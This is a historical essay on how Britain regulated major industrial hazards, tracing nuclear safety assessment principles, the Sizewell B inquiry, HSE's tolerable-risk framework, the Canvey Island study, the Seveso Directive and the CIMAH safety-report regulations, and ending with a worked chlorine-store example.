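Assessors also counted the barriers between a fault and a release. The NII defined a barrier as a set of safety systems that could bring the release within the limits. A fault needed two independent barriers if its release would exceed the Emergency Reference Level and it was expected more often than about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. One barrier was enough for any other fault.

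HSE doubted that anyone could justify claiming much better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single barrier. The protection in the worked example is that reliable, but the pumps fail once in a hundred years. If the release exceeded the Emergency Reference Level, the assessor would therefore ask for a second barrier, even though multiplying the two figures gives only one release in a million reactor-years. Requiring a second barrier gave some protection against mistakes in the calculation. A barrier did not count if the fault could damage it.

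Analysing every possible fault separately was impossible, so an operator could group similar faults and examine the worst in each group. The assessor had to check that the chosen fault was at least as bad as the others in its group, and that the operator had considered a wide enough range of faults. The assessor then plotted the faults' consequences against their frequency, looking for groups that together added significantly to the risk, which dealt with one of the gaps in Farmer's proposal.

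The operator had to test its computer models against experiments that reasonably resembled the real plant. Where data were poor, it had to use cautious figures. It could not extend results beyond the range of its tests without a good physical reason. The inspectors later rejected the case for the Trawsfynydd pressure vessels on much the same ground.

If a design could not meet the rules on doses and barriers, the NII could examine it as a special case, taking account of what it had accepted before. Over time these decisions would set precedents, much as court judgments do, and the NII expected to revise the principles in light of them.

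### Why the Principles did not bind designers

British law already required operators to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable. If the regulator had turned its figures into design rules, a company could have met them and made no further improvements, even cheap ones. HSE also said that imposing the figures would take away the flexibility operators needed to carry out that duty.

Assessors therefore used the numbers to decide how closely to examine a design. If the estimated risk was below the stated level, the assessor could check that the estimate was sound without working out in detail whether further improvements were worthwhile. If it was above the level, the assessor had to review the designer's reasons, but could still accept the design if it followed good engineering practice and the designer had properly considered the cost of doing better. A few requirements were absolute,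 including the maximum permissible doses.

HSE said that the extent to which a design met the Principles would be an important factor in any licensing decision, so a designer who ignored them would be taking a considerable commercial risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* are still written mainly for inspectors, although designers may use them to learn what the regulator expects.

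The 1979 text covered management procedures only under quality assurance, which was an important omission. ONR dates the text's publication to April 1979, just after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misread signals and suspended the emergency cooling. That one decision disabled a protection system designed for exactly that kind of emergency. By 1992 HSE was saying that it considered an operator's management and safety culture critically important to its assessments.

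### The argument over Sizewell B

The CEGB applied in January 1981 for consent to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, according to The National Archives. Until then, Britain's commercial stations had used gas-cooled reactors. *Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom* explains that the NII had studied pressurised water reactors in 1977 and found no fundamental safety obstacle to introducing them, but had identified uncertainties it would have to resolve for any particular design.

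The phrase "safety case" was in use in Parliament by December 1979, when Renée Short asked the government to publish the safety case documents for the American-designed reactor. The minister, Norman Lamont, replied that the CEGB would have to submit a safety case to the NII with any licence application, but had not yet done so (Hansard, 1979).

Sir Frank Layfield, a barrister, held a public inquiry into the CEGB's application from January 1983 to March 1985. It dealt with the whole proposal, including the economic case, and was separate from the licensing process. Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* lists safety evidence on the probability of accidents, the use of computers to model the plant and the reliability of its operators. One topic was the loss of the reactor's cooling water. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and its metal tubes can soften and swell, narrowing the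 gaps that emergency cooling water has to flow through.

The assessment at Sizewell went further than the 1979 Principles in putting numbers on large accidents. *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Power Reactors* (1988), an amendment the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) issued that December, added the Sizewell procedure to the Principles. Any single accident that could cause a large uncontrolled release had to have a frequency below one in 10 million reactor-years, and all such accidents together had to come below one in a million. The NII defined the frequency of a single accident as the frequency of the original fault multiplied by the chance of failing to control it. The fault in the worked example, at one in a million, would be ten times too frequent for a single accident if it led to a large release.

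Objectors criticised the safety criteria themselves, and *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987) covers their criticism alongside the radiological risks and the safety of the fuel cycle. Some engineers also doubted that anyone could calculate such small probabilities. Critchley finished his thesis in December 1984, during the hearings. He argued that a rare nuclear disaster was a unique event, not part of any stable series from which one could calculate a frequency, so predictions of its likelihood were "illusory". He put more trust in engineers inspecting the plant during construction and operation.

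Good data for estimating failure rates were also hard to find. Patterson (1985), in *Going Critical*, a history very critical of the industry, pointed out that each group of companies building Britain's first commercial stations had produced its own design, so every new station was partly a prototype. This left less experience with any one design. Pressurised water reactors had a longer record abroad, but Sizewell B would be Britain's first power station to use one.

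Critchley's objection is persuasive when someone presents one in a million as a forecast. It is weaker when engineers use the same method to compare two designs or find a weak point, because an error common to both calculations may not change which design appears safer. HSE accepted much of this. It warned readers not to take such a figure literally, and thought the analysis was most useful for making people examine the design systematically.

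### What Layfield concluded

Layfield recommended that the government let the CEGB build the station. According to the NII's amendment, he accepted the assessment method as valid. He was also confident that the CEGB and the NII could take the necessary precautions. The Spectator (1987) agreed with him that the risk of a catastrophe was tiny enough to accept, but noted that the CEGB had chosen a lovely, thinly populated coast because relatively few people would be nearby in an accident.

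The report came out in January 1987 and ran to more than 3,000 pages, but it did not mention Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that had exploded in April 1986, a year after the hearings closed. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1987), an MP who opposed the station called the report out of date and said that its recommendation depended on assumptions about fuel prices and the probabilities of safety. Chernobyl was a different type of reactor, so the accident did not disprove the figures for Sizewell. But Chernobyl's operators had removed one safety device after another for a test, and a calculation that treats those devices as independent would have missed this.

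The government gave consent on 12 March 1987, but the NII and the CEGB were still completing the pre-construction safety report at the end of April, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1987). The NII had said that it saw no substantial safety obstacles to a licence, but the public inquiry could examine only an unfinished version of the safety argument, and the NII would have the final say on whether it was good enough. Layfield wanted the CEGB to publish the completed report. The minister agreed in principle and urged the CEGB to publish it as far as commercial confidentiality allowed.

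Layfield also found that the CEGB's own design criteria did not fully match the NII's Principles. According to ONR, he asked the two bodies to remove avoidable inconsistencies, which led to the amendment of December 1988. He also recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable, to individuals and to society. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people did not have enough information to understand how the regulator made its decisions.

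### The 1988 paper on tolerable risk

HSE published its answer on 4 February 1988 (Hansard, 1988), five months before Piper Alpha exploded. It wrote the paper for the general public. HSE later recalled that, until Layfield's report, people had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, and that some experts thought the public did not want to know.

HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further when possible.

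The paper divided risks into three bands. Risks in the top band were so high that no ordinary benefit could justify them. HSE set the lower limit of this band at a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, roughly the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced. For a member of the public living near a hazardous plant, the limit was 1 in 10,000, about the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. Risks in the bottom band were around 1 in a million a year or less, comparable with the chance of being electrocuted at home, and HSE thought people could broadly accept them. In the middle band, the operator had to reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

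HSE revised the paper in 1992, after a second reactor inquiry, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. It kept the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public but added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. The inspector at Hinkley Point, Michael Barnes, had wanted 1 in 100,000 as the limit, but HSE did not think the risk achievable at a new nuclear station should decide what was tolerable at every industrial plant.

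The original paper had also estimated the chance that a reactor would fail and cause an uncontrolled release at about one in a million a year. This calculation left out some kinds of human error and other things that engineers could not yet quantify. Allowing for them, HSE thought the true figure lay between one in a million and one in 100,000. For a programme of a hundred reactors, that means a release every 1,000 to 10,000 years. The allowance was a matter of judgement, but readers could see that HSE had made it.

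HSE had more trouble with the risk to society as a whole. A large accident might contaminate farmland, force the authorities to abandon property and frighten people far away, and HSE knew of no agreed way to add these losses to the deaths. HSE could suggest limits for one person's risk by comparing that risk with everyday dangers, but there was no such comparison for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

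HSE said in its 1992 revision that the people who had to bear a risk, and not experts alone, should make the final judgement about it, with the best technical advice available. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, had invited comments on the 1988 version and had received them from 24 organisations and individuals by late July 1988 (Hansard, 1988).

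## Why chemical sites were given a duty to report instead of a licence

After the Flixborough explosion, the government decided that companies running the most dangerous chemical works should study their own hazards and send HSE a report, rather than hold a licence as nuclear stations did. HSE did not have to approve the report. The decision took ten years to reach, and for much of that time Britain was also negotiating a European directive on the same subject.

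### The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards

In November 1974 Michael Foot, the Employment Secretary, told the Commons that the new committee's proposed task was to identify the types of plant that could seriously endanger employees, the public or the environment, and to advise on controlling their siting, design, operation and maintenance (Hansard, 1974). Nuclear plants were outside its remit. These subjects were much like those covered by nuclear licence conditions, so the committee could easily have proposed a licence.

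The ACMH published three reports, which Williams (1992) dates to 1976, 1979 and 1984. The first set out the strategy, which Allison (1995), a senior HSE official, summarised in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* as identification, prevention and control, and mitigation.

Suppose a site stores liquefied petroleum gas near a housing estate. Its operator would first recognise that the site could cause a major accident and tell the authorities what it held. Engineers would then work out how a tank or pipe might fail and how far the burning gas could reach, and choose precautions accordingly. Some risk would remain, so the operator and the emergency services would plan for an escape of gas, someone would tell the residents what to do, and the council would avoid allowing more houses nearby.

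Planning controls mattered a good deal to the committee. Since 1972 the government had advised councils to consult the Factory Inspectorate about building on or near hazardous sites. According to HSE's *About land use planning*, the committee accepted that nobody could keep all the surrounding land empty, but thought it "wise to avoid a substantial growth in population" near an existing plant. Its second report also proposed changes to planning law. Hansard (1981) records an MP raising similar ideas, including one to stop companies introducing a major hazard to a site without planning permission.

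The third report split the strategy into more steps by separating the recognition of a hazard from its identification. By then Britain had agreed to the European directive, so only the first two reports influenced the choice between licensing and reporting.

### The argument against licensing

The ACMH argued in its second report that strongly interventionist licensing had built-in drawbacks. Cullen described two of them in his lecture: it tended to shift responsibility away from the operator, and it discouraged innovation and development.

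The point about responsibility is partly psychological. Once an inspector has approved a plant, its managers may treat the approval as proof that the plant is safe and stop looking for faults. After an accident, they can blame the inspector for missing the fault. Robens had made much the same complaint about detailed regulations.

Britain's experience of licensing dangerous liquids gave this some support. In May 1975 an MP told the Commons that Essex County Council, the licensing authority for Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, had assured him that it was keeping a careful watch and had made 17 inspections in a year. He compared this assurance with the findings on Flixborough (Hansard, 1975), where the licences had covered only a small fraction of the dangerous liquids on the site. Flixborough's weak licensing shows that a licence can give false comfort, but we can learn little from it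 about a regime in which expert inspectors examine the whole design.

A company that needs permission for every new design has a reason to repeat one the regulator has already approved, even if a newer process would be safer or need a smaller stock of dangerous material. Chemical companies alter their plants often, so waiting for permission could also delay improvements.

Under the committee's alternative, "supervised self-regulation", the operator would examine its own plant, decide on precautions and explain them to HSE. HSE would question the explanation, inspect the site and, if necessary, use its powers under the 1974 Act. Wilkinson warned against calling this simply "self-regulation", which usually means that an organisation regulates itself without direct intervention. He thought the system could work only if the regulator was competent and had enough staff to check what happened in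 practice.

Under supervised self-regulation, the plant keeps running while the regulator works through the report, whereas a slow regulator delays the operator under licensing. A shortage of inspectors is therefore less visible than it would be under licensing, and possibly more dangerous.

### The case for licensing

Nuclear licensing is the best counterexample to the committee's argument. The licensee, not the inspectors, remained responsible for the reactor's safety. Licensing also did not stop the industry from trying new designs, since Britain's early commercial stations differed widely. It could be expensive, as the halt at Hartlepool showed, but pre-construction reports reduced the risk of such expense.

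A licence also lets the regulator act before a plant is built, when changes cost least. Moving a storage tank on a drawing costs very little, but moving it after a company has built the plant and a council has allowed houses around it may be almost impossible. In 1978 Cyril Smith, an MP, suggested a middle course when he asked about requiring every planning application for a notifiable site to include an HSE certificate stating the conditions that would make the proposal acceptable. The minister was waiting for the committee's second report (Hansard, 1978). In April 1980 the HSE group that advised councils on hazardous developments still could not enforce its recommendations (Hansard, 1980).

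Much of western Europe already licensed chemical works. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) describes licensing systems in Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The Belgian and French systems went back to a Napoleonic decree of 1810. In France, applicants had to supply a study of major accident hazards, and the public could read the file. These systems show that licensing was practicable, but not that it prevented disasters. The Commission thought most existing laws concentrated on pollution and ordinary working conditions, and were often incomplete on major accidents. The accidents it listed included one in 1975 at Beek in the Netherlands, which had a licensing system.

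The committee had a stronger practical argument than the one about responsibility. A few large organisations ran Britain's nuclear stations, while the chemical industry had many companies using very different processes. Licensing them all would have required a large, expert inspectorate. In June 1980 the MP Bob Cryer told the Commons that HSE had 665 factory inspectors, had recruited none that year and faced a 6 per cent cut (Hansard, 1980). Licensing only the most dangerous sites would have been more manageable, and the nuclear example suggests it could have worked.

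### Calculating the risks at Canvey Island

To report on their hazards, companies needed a way to judge how serious each one was. Parts of the industry already did this privately. Lees (1982) gives the example of ICI, a large chemical company, which used fault trees (diagrams of how faults combine) to estimate accident frequencies while designing the automatic shutdown systems for an ethylene oxide plant. Public studies came later, and Lees's example is Canvey Island.

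About 33,000 people lived on Canvey, close to large stores of oil and gas and across the water from more plants in Thurrock. The two roads off the island met at a single roundabout. Two companies also had permission to build oil refineries there. In July 1974 the local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, held up the business of the Commons with what he called the longest back-bench speech for over a century. The government then held an inquiry, which recommended withdrawing one of the permissions. One of the inquiry's assessors suggested studying all the area's risks together, including the chance that an accident at one site would set off another.

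HSE began the study in April 1976 and published it on 20 June 1978. It gave the technical work to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the Atomic Energy Authority (Hansard (1978)). Farmer had worked on the frequency of reactor accidents while at the Authority, so HSE was now using nuclear expertise on chemical plants.

The investigators visited each site and asked what could go wrong. For every accident that might cause a number of casualties, they estimated how likely it was and how many people it would hurt. They included ships, lorries, trains and pipelines as well as fixed plant, and HSE told them to err on the side of pessimism. According to Braine's summary in Hansard (1978), they found among other things that:

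- people in the area faced about three times the risk from industrial accidents found elsewhere in the country
- the British Gas terminal accounted for roughly a third of the risk from existing plants
- earlier assumptions about how escaping ammonia behaved were wrong, and in some weather a spill could kill people unless they left quickly
- the suggested improvements would cut the risk by half, and probably by three-quarters.

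The investigators also found that none of the companies had systematically examined and documented the few serious accidents that might harm people outside their sites. This was probably the best evidence for a reporting duty, because the companies had not done this work voluntarily, even though they operated beside thousands of homes.

British Gas soon agreed to empty a pipeline containing liquefied petroleum gas and planned to reduce its stocks. HSE discussed larger containment walls with the owners of two tank farms. It believed that the general duties in the 1974 Act already let it insist on all the improvements, but it rarely used formal enforcement. By October 1981 it had served three enforcement notices, all on one installation, and begun one prosecution, according to Hansard (1981).

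HSE published a second study in 1981. HSE later estimated that, after the improvements, the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year, and used this figure as a benchmark when it discussed the risks from nuclear power.

### Objections to the Canvey study

Braine welcomed the 1978 study but thought it had serious flaws. He objected that averaging the risk across an area nine miles long hid the danger to families living beside the gas terminal, who he guessed were ten times more at risk. The minister, Guy Barnett, answered that the investigators had calculated the risks for specific places, five of them on the island.

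Braine's complaint about evacuation was harder to answer. For most of the accidents, the study advised people to stay indoors and shut their windows. Braine asked who would have time to warn them if a cloud of gas was moving towards their homes. Clearing the island would take several hours, and he said the study had neglected how people would behave in an emergency.

Braine also discovered that HSE had left out an appendix in which British Gas discussed explosions of liquefied natural gas. The company's experts believed the gas could not explode in the open air, and he thought they were taking the danger too lightly. He suspected that vested interests had put pressure on the authors, but offered no direct evidence.

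The most heated argument was over HSE's conclusion that the refineries could go ahead if the companies built them to its requirements. Braine called this "a lunatic conclusion". HSE's reasoning was consistent, because improvements to the old plants could remove more risk than the new refineries added. But residents could reasonably want the full reduction in risk, and a risk calculation could not settle whether they should have it. According to Braine, about a thousand people came to a public meeting with the people who wrote the report and left unconvinced.

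Braine also believed that residents would face above-average risks even after the improvements. If the figures are comparable, he was right on the lower estimate of the reduction, because halving a risk three times the national level leaves it at one and a half times that level. A cut of three-quarters would bring it below the national level.

*Canvey* showed that investigators could compare very different dangers and use the results to decide what to fix. It did not prove that anyone could predict chemical disasters accurately, because accidents on that scale are too rare to check the figures against. *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, calls it the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom. The assessment took two years and, by Braine's account, £400,000 of public money. HSE could hardly do the same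 for every hazardous site in the country, so companies would have to do most of the analysis themselves.

### The British proposals of 1978

The Health and Safety Commission published its draft Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey) Regulations on 16 June 1978, four days before the Canvey study (Hansard, 1978). Barrell explained in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey)* that a site's duties would depend on how much of each listed substance it held. Some sites would only have to notify the authorities, others would need a hazard survey, and the draft also provided for detailed assessment.

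Barrell expected a company to assume in its survey that every tank held the most it ever would. The company also had to consider whether separate pieces of equipment could fail together. For example, if a leak in a reactor might drain the vessel feeding it before anyone could shut the valve between them, the company should count the contents of both.

HSE had already seen some surveys of this kind, and their quality varied. Managers at some companies had discussed the hazards informally, which Barrell thought suitable only for simple plants. Other companies used checklists or fault trees. In another method, a team took each pipe on a drawing and used guide words to ask what would happen if it carried too much, too little or the wrong substance.

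More worryingly, a significant number of companies based their surveys on important assumptions without giving evidence for them. Some listed possible causes of an accident, such as corrosion or operator error, without explaining them. Others did not say whether valves would move to a safe position if they failed. HSE could check these assumptions only by spending a disproportionate amount of its time.

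This was a problem for supervised self-regulation, which saves the regulator work only if the operator explains its reasoning well enough for someone else to check. Barrell wanted HSE and the industry to agree early on acceptable assumptions, so that each company would not have to work them out separately.

### The Seveso Directive

Work on a European law overlapped with the British draft. In May 1978 a minister said HSE officials were taking part in informal talks on a directive and knew the directive had to be compatible with any regulations based on the ACMH's first report (Hansard, 1978).

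The European Commission published its proposal in July 1979. It said debates after Seveso had led it to act, but it also cited Flixborough and other accidents. It had an economic motive too, because companies in countries with strict rules had higher costs than their competitors elsewhere. The Commission chose notification partly because it would let companies and the authorities keep talking to each other. It limited the most detailed duties to particularly dangerous activities, so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle.

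The member states changed the proposal considerably during the negotiations. Patrick Mayhew, the employment minister, described the latest version to the Commons on 23 June 1980:

| Subject | Proposal of July 1979 | Draft of June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Less hazardous sites | Write a safety report and make it available to the authorities | Be able to show the authorities that the site has identified its hazards and taken suitable precautions |
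| Most hazardous sites | Send the authorities a detailed notification | Send a notification comparable to the British hazard survey |
| Deciding which sites are most hazardous | A list of substances, plus tests of toxicity | A list of substances with stated quantities |
| New or modified plant | The authorities must be satisfied that it meets the Directive before it operates | The authorities no longer have to check this first |

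The last change was especially important because Britain would have had something close to licensing if HSE had needed to satisfy itself about every new plant and modification beforehand. Mayhew said the original proposal would have greatly increased the work for both industry and HSE, and that the revised one would add far less.

Members on both sides attacked the government. Harold Walker, for Labour, complained that Britain still had no regulations almost six years after Flixborough, and Cryer said the inertia of HSE and the Health and Safety Commission had left the initiative to Brussels. The Conservative Tony Marlow said that industry needed the measure "like a hole in the head". Another Conservative asked for an exemption for maturing Scotch whisky, which was flammable enough to count as a hazardous substance. Mayhew would not promise one, because whisky stored in bulk could be a severe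 hazard.

In October 1981, negotiations on the draft Directive were stuck on a clause about warning neighbouring countries of hazards that might affect their citizens, according to Marshall (1982). The European Community adopted the Directive in June 1982.

### What passed between Britain and Europe

In 1982 Britain also made the Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations, which required companies to tell HSE about sites that held more than a set quantity of a listed substance. The regulations put the identification part of the ACMH's strategy into law. The hazard survey in the 1978 draft never became law in its own right, because the safety report required by the Directive took its place.

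British ideas had clearly influenced the Directive. Mayhew told the Commons that the Commission had adopted some features of the British draft, and Allison later wrote that emerging British ideas had greatly influenced the result. Both spoke for the British side and may have given it too much credit. The Commission's own survey of national laws partly supports them, because it describes the British plan for simple declarations and fuller hazard surveys. But it also describes a Dutch law of 1977 that already required a detailed safety report covering accident hazards and emergency measures, so Britain was not the only source of the idea.

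The Directive added a longer list of substances to the British plans and gave the public a right to information about nearby hazards. The 1974 Act already included a power to make employers provide such information, but Walker pointed out that no government had used it. The Directive also covered damage to the environment, although in 1980 the British government had wanted to restrict it to substances that directly affected people.

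Perhaps the Directive's most useful contribution was a deadline. Britain had published its draft regulations in 1978 and was still consulting on them two years later. The negotiations over the Directive may have caused some of that delay, because there was little point in making regulations that would soon be replaced. Once the Community adopted the Directive, Britain had to put it into law.

When the government laid the CIMAH Regulations before Parliament on 18 December 1984, the minister Peter Bottomley said that they implemented the Seveso Directive and presented them as part of a framework Britain had been developing for a decade (Hansard, 1984). Both descriptions are accurate. The proposed terms of reference for the ACMH predate the Seveso accident by 20 months, so Britain would probably have required some kind of hazard report anyway. The accident explains why the duty came through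 a European directive, and it also explains some of the duty's content.

Britain relied on the report alone, but the Directive did not require this. Countries that already licensed their chemical works could use the report alongside the licence. Britain had no general licence for such plants and did not create one. Cullen later decided that this arrangement was not strict enough for offshore platforms.

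## What a CIMAH safety report had to contain

Schedule 6 of the CIMAH Regulations required the operator of a top-tier site to describe its dangerous substances, plant and management, the major accidents that might happen there, and its measures against them. It did not require the operator to state how likely an accident was or to prove that the site was safe enough. Regulation 4 imposed a separate duty that came closer to requiring proof and applied to many more sites.

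Northern Ireland had its own version, the *Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1985*. It used the same regulation numbers and implemented the same European rules, but gave one government department the work that HSE and local authorities did in Britain.

### Which sites came under the Regulations

The duties applied to whoever controlled an industrial activity involving dangerous substances. The Regulations called this person the manufacturer, even if the business only stored chemicals made by others. Nuclear installations, defence sites, licensed explosives factories, mines and quarries were exempt, so a nuclear site with a large stock of toxic gas did not have to submit a CIMAH report on it. Britton's *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports* said that the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which replaced CIMAH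 in 1999, would cover chemical hazards at licensed nuclear sites.

A plant that processed chemicals came under regulation 4 if any of them was toxic, flammable or explosive enough to meet the tests in Schedule 1. For example, a substance counted as very toxic if a swallowed dose of five milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats in a test. Processing had no minimum quantity, although an operation was exempt if it could not cause a major accident. A site that only stored chemicals came under regulation 4 if it held at least a set quantity of a listed substance.

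Larger quantities made a site top-tier and brought in regulations 7 to 12, which covered the safety report, emergency plans and information for neighbours. These are some of the original thresholds, in tonnes:

| Substance | Storage only: regulation 4 | Storage only: full duties | Processing: full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| Ammonia | 60 | 600 | 500 |
| Acrylonitrile | 350 | 5,000 | 200 |
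| Sulphur dioxide | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flammable gases | 50 | 300 | 200 |
| Highly flammable liquids | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The threshold for processing a substance was usually lower than the threshold for storing it, presumably because more can go wrong when a plant heats, pumps and mixes it. Sulphur dioxide was an exception until 1988. The most poisonous substances had very low processing thresholds, such as one kilogram for dioxin, which had escaped at Seveso.

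An operator had to add together the contents of any of its stores that were less than 500 metres apart, so it could not avoid the full duties by splitting its stock into several small stores. It also had to count stores that were farther apart together if an accident at one could make an accident at another worse.

In February 1985, the Labour MP John Prescott asked the Commons to annul the Regulations. He complained that only about 250 "top-tier" sites would owe the full duties. In his own area, Humberside, 42 plants had notified HSE under the 1982 regulations, but only 12 would be top-tier. The Conservative MP Tony Baldry replied that regulation 4 applied to many more sites than 250, and the text of the Regulations supports him. Prescott lost the vote by 140 to 40, according to Hansard.

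Prescott also said that the Regulations would not have covered Flixborough. He was wrong about regulation 4, because cyclohexane easily met the test for flammability, but he may have been right about the safety report. Nypro's stock of roughly 1,200 tonnes was far below the 50,000-tonne threshold for highly flammable liquids. A separate 200-tonne threshold applied to flammable liquids under high pressure and temperature, like the cyclohexane in Nypro's reactors, so whether Nypro needed a report would have depended on how much of its stock counted towards that threshold.

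### Showing safe operation on request

Regulation 4 required the operator to be able to show "at any time", with evidence including documents, that it had identified its major accident hazards. The operator also had to show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent such accidents and limit their consequences, and had given people on the site the information, training and equipment they needed to stay safe.

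A major accident meant an event, such as a large fire, explosion or escape of gas, that resulted from "uncontrolled developments" at the site and put people or the environment in serious danger. The danger could be immediate or delayed, so the definition covered the release of a poison that took years to harm anyone.

Lower-tier sites did not have to send HSE anything under this regulation unless an inspector asked. But a company that had never studied its hazards would have had little to show, so the duty gave it a reason to study them beforehand.

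### Writing the report and keeping it up to date

Regulation 7 required an operator to write a report and send it to HSE at least three months before starting a top-tier activity, unless HSE agreed to a shorter time. Once that time had passed, the operator could start without waiting for approval. Existing sites had until July 1989 to send a full report if they gave HSE basic details by April 1985, including the largest quantity of each substance they were likely to hold. In Northern Ireland the department could excuse an existing site from sending its report, but not from writing one.

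Britton explained that the Regulations required a report for each hazardous installation. A large chemical works might contain several, so its operator could have to submit several reports and repeat much the same account of the works' management in each.

Regulation 8 required a new report three months before any change that could materially affect the information in the last one. Even without such a change, the operator had to write another within three years, taking account of new technical knowledge and better methods of assessing hazards.

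A top-tier works that wanted to replace a reactor with a temporary pipe, as Nypro did, might have had to explain the change to HSE first. But the operator had to recognise that the change was important, which the staff at Flixborough had not done. A careful operator would have needed a way to check every modification, including those that looked trivial.

If a safety report lacked information that HSE reasonably needed to evaluate the hazards, regulation 9 let HSE demand it. Under the Northern Ireland Regulations, an operator that ignored the demand had a defence against prosecution until the regulator had served an improvement notice and the deadline for complying had passed.

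### Emergency plans and information for neighbours

Under regulation 10 the operator had to write an emergency plan for the site. The plan named the person responsible for safety and those who could put the plan into action, and the operator had to tell everyone on the site what it meant for them. The operator also had to consult whoever it thought appropriate. Prescott thought this too loose, because an operator that disagreed with the local authority could consult someone else.

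Local authorities in Britain had to prepare a second emergency plan, for the area outside the site, and could charge the operator for it. Regulation 11 required the operator to give them the information they reasonably needed, including the "nature, extent and likely effects off-site" of possible major accidents. Schedule 6 did not explicitly require the safety report to describe these effects, so some of the most useful analysis might reach the emergency planners without appearing in the report.

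Regulation 12 gave people living nearby a right to learn that the authorities knew about the activity, what the hazard was, what safety measures applied, and how to behave in an accident. They did not receive the report itself, and the law restricted what HSE could disclose from it. In the debate, Prescott read out an editorial by Alex Crawford in the magazine *Health and Safety at Work*, which complained that neighbours had no right to challenge the manufacturer's description of the hazard or its safety measures.

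### The four parts of Schedule 6

Schedule 6 divided the report's contents into information about the substances, the installation, its management and the possible accidents.

For each dangerous substance present in a top-tier quantity, the operator gave its name, purity and main impurities, briefly described its hazards, and explained how to detect it.

In the part on the installation, the operator had to include a map of the surrounding area and a scale plan showing where it kept significant quantities of each substance. It had to describe the process or storage and the conditions in which it normally held the substance, such as pressure and temperature. It also had to give the largest number of people likely to be on the site and describe the land use and population nearby.

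On management, the operator had to explain who controlled the activity, how it trained people, and what arrangements ensured that the safety equipment was "properly designed, constructed, tested, operated, inspected and maintained". Taken seriously, that phrase covers most of what keeps a plant safe. But the schedule did not require the operator to explain how it checked that its arrangements worked, or how it supervised contractors. Mansfield noted in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* that CIMAH put less emphasis on management systems than the offshore rules then in preparation.

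The part on accidents required the most thought. The operator described what might cause a major accident and the measures it had taken to prevent, control or minimise it. It also had to provide:

- a diagram of the plant showing the features that mattered for safety
- the emergency procedures
- the prevailing weather
- an estimate of how many people on the site an accident might expose to danger.

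### A worked example: a chlorine store

Suppose a distributor keeps liquid chlorine in four pressurised tanks, each holding 60 tonnes. Two are in one compound and two in another, 300 metres away. Each compound holds 120 tonnes, which is below the Regulations' original threshold of 200 tonnes for a safety report. But because the compounds are less than 500 metres apart, the Regulations require the distributor to count all 240 tonnes and write a report.

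Stores of this general kind were fairly common. In Hansard's *Dangerous Substances*, a minister said that 153 installations had notified HSE under the 1982 regulations because they stored chlorine, although most may have held much less than this one.

The distributor first describes the chlorine, which is 99.5 per cent pure with traces of water. The purity matters because damp chlorine corrodes steel. The gas is heavier than air, so it can spread along the ground, and breathing it damages the lungs. Detectors around the tanks can pick it up at low concentrations.

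The map shows a school 600 metres north-east of the tanks and about 3,000 people living within a kilometre. The scale plan shows 120 tonnes in each compound. Chlorine arrives by rail and leaves by road tanker, and the distributor keeps it liquid under pressure at ordinary temperatures. Up to 25 people work on the site by day and six at night.

The distributor names the site manager as the person responsible for safety. The shift supervisors can sound the alarm and call the fire brigade. An outside engineer inspects the tanks, fitters test the emergency valves every three months, and operators practise stopping a leak while wearing breathing apparatus.

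The distributor then works out how chlorine might escape. A worn hose could burst while staff were filling a road tanker, or a driver could pull away with the hose still connected. Chlorine would pour out at 10 kilograms a second. An automatic valve should stop it within 30 seconds, limiting the escape to 300 kilograms. If the valve stuck, an operator might need 20 minutes to close another by hand, and the escape would grow to 12 tonnes. If a tank split open, all 60 tonnes could escape.

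The distributor lists its precautions: a barrier that keeps the tanker in place until someone disconnects the hose, regular hose replacement, the gas detectors and the automatic valve. It adds that the wind usually blows from the south-west, towards the school, and that a cloud would disperse slowly on a still night. All 25 people on the site during the day might be in danger.

The local authority needs to know how far the gas could travel in each case. If the distributor supplied figures only for the smallest leak, the authority might plan to close one road when it needed to warn the school. In December 1992 an MP asked whether off-site plans allowed for the catastrophic failure of a chlorine store, and the minister replied that planners had to take account of the full range of possible events (Hansard, 1992). The distributor would therefore have to include the split tank, even if it thought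 a split very unlikely.

### What Schedule 6 left open

Schedule 6 required the report to describe the conditions or events that could cause an accident, but not how often they might occur, so the distributor could meet this requirement without calculating any probabilities.

Suppose the distributor did the calculation anyway. If a hose bursts once in 50 years and the automatic valve fails once in every 100 demands, a 12-tonne escape should happen about once in 5,000 years (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year). The distributor could use this figure to judge whether a second valve was worth buying. Without it, a reader would know that the larger escape was possible, but not how often to expect it.

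HSE evidently wanted some indication of how likely accidents were. Welsh, in *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports*, listed the lack of this among the shortcomings of early reports and suggested that even a rough ranking would have helped. A ranking might well be enough for a simple chlorine store, where good engineers could agree on the main dangers, but it would be less useful at a complicated works, where an accident might require several faults at once.

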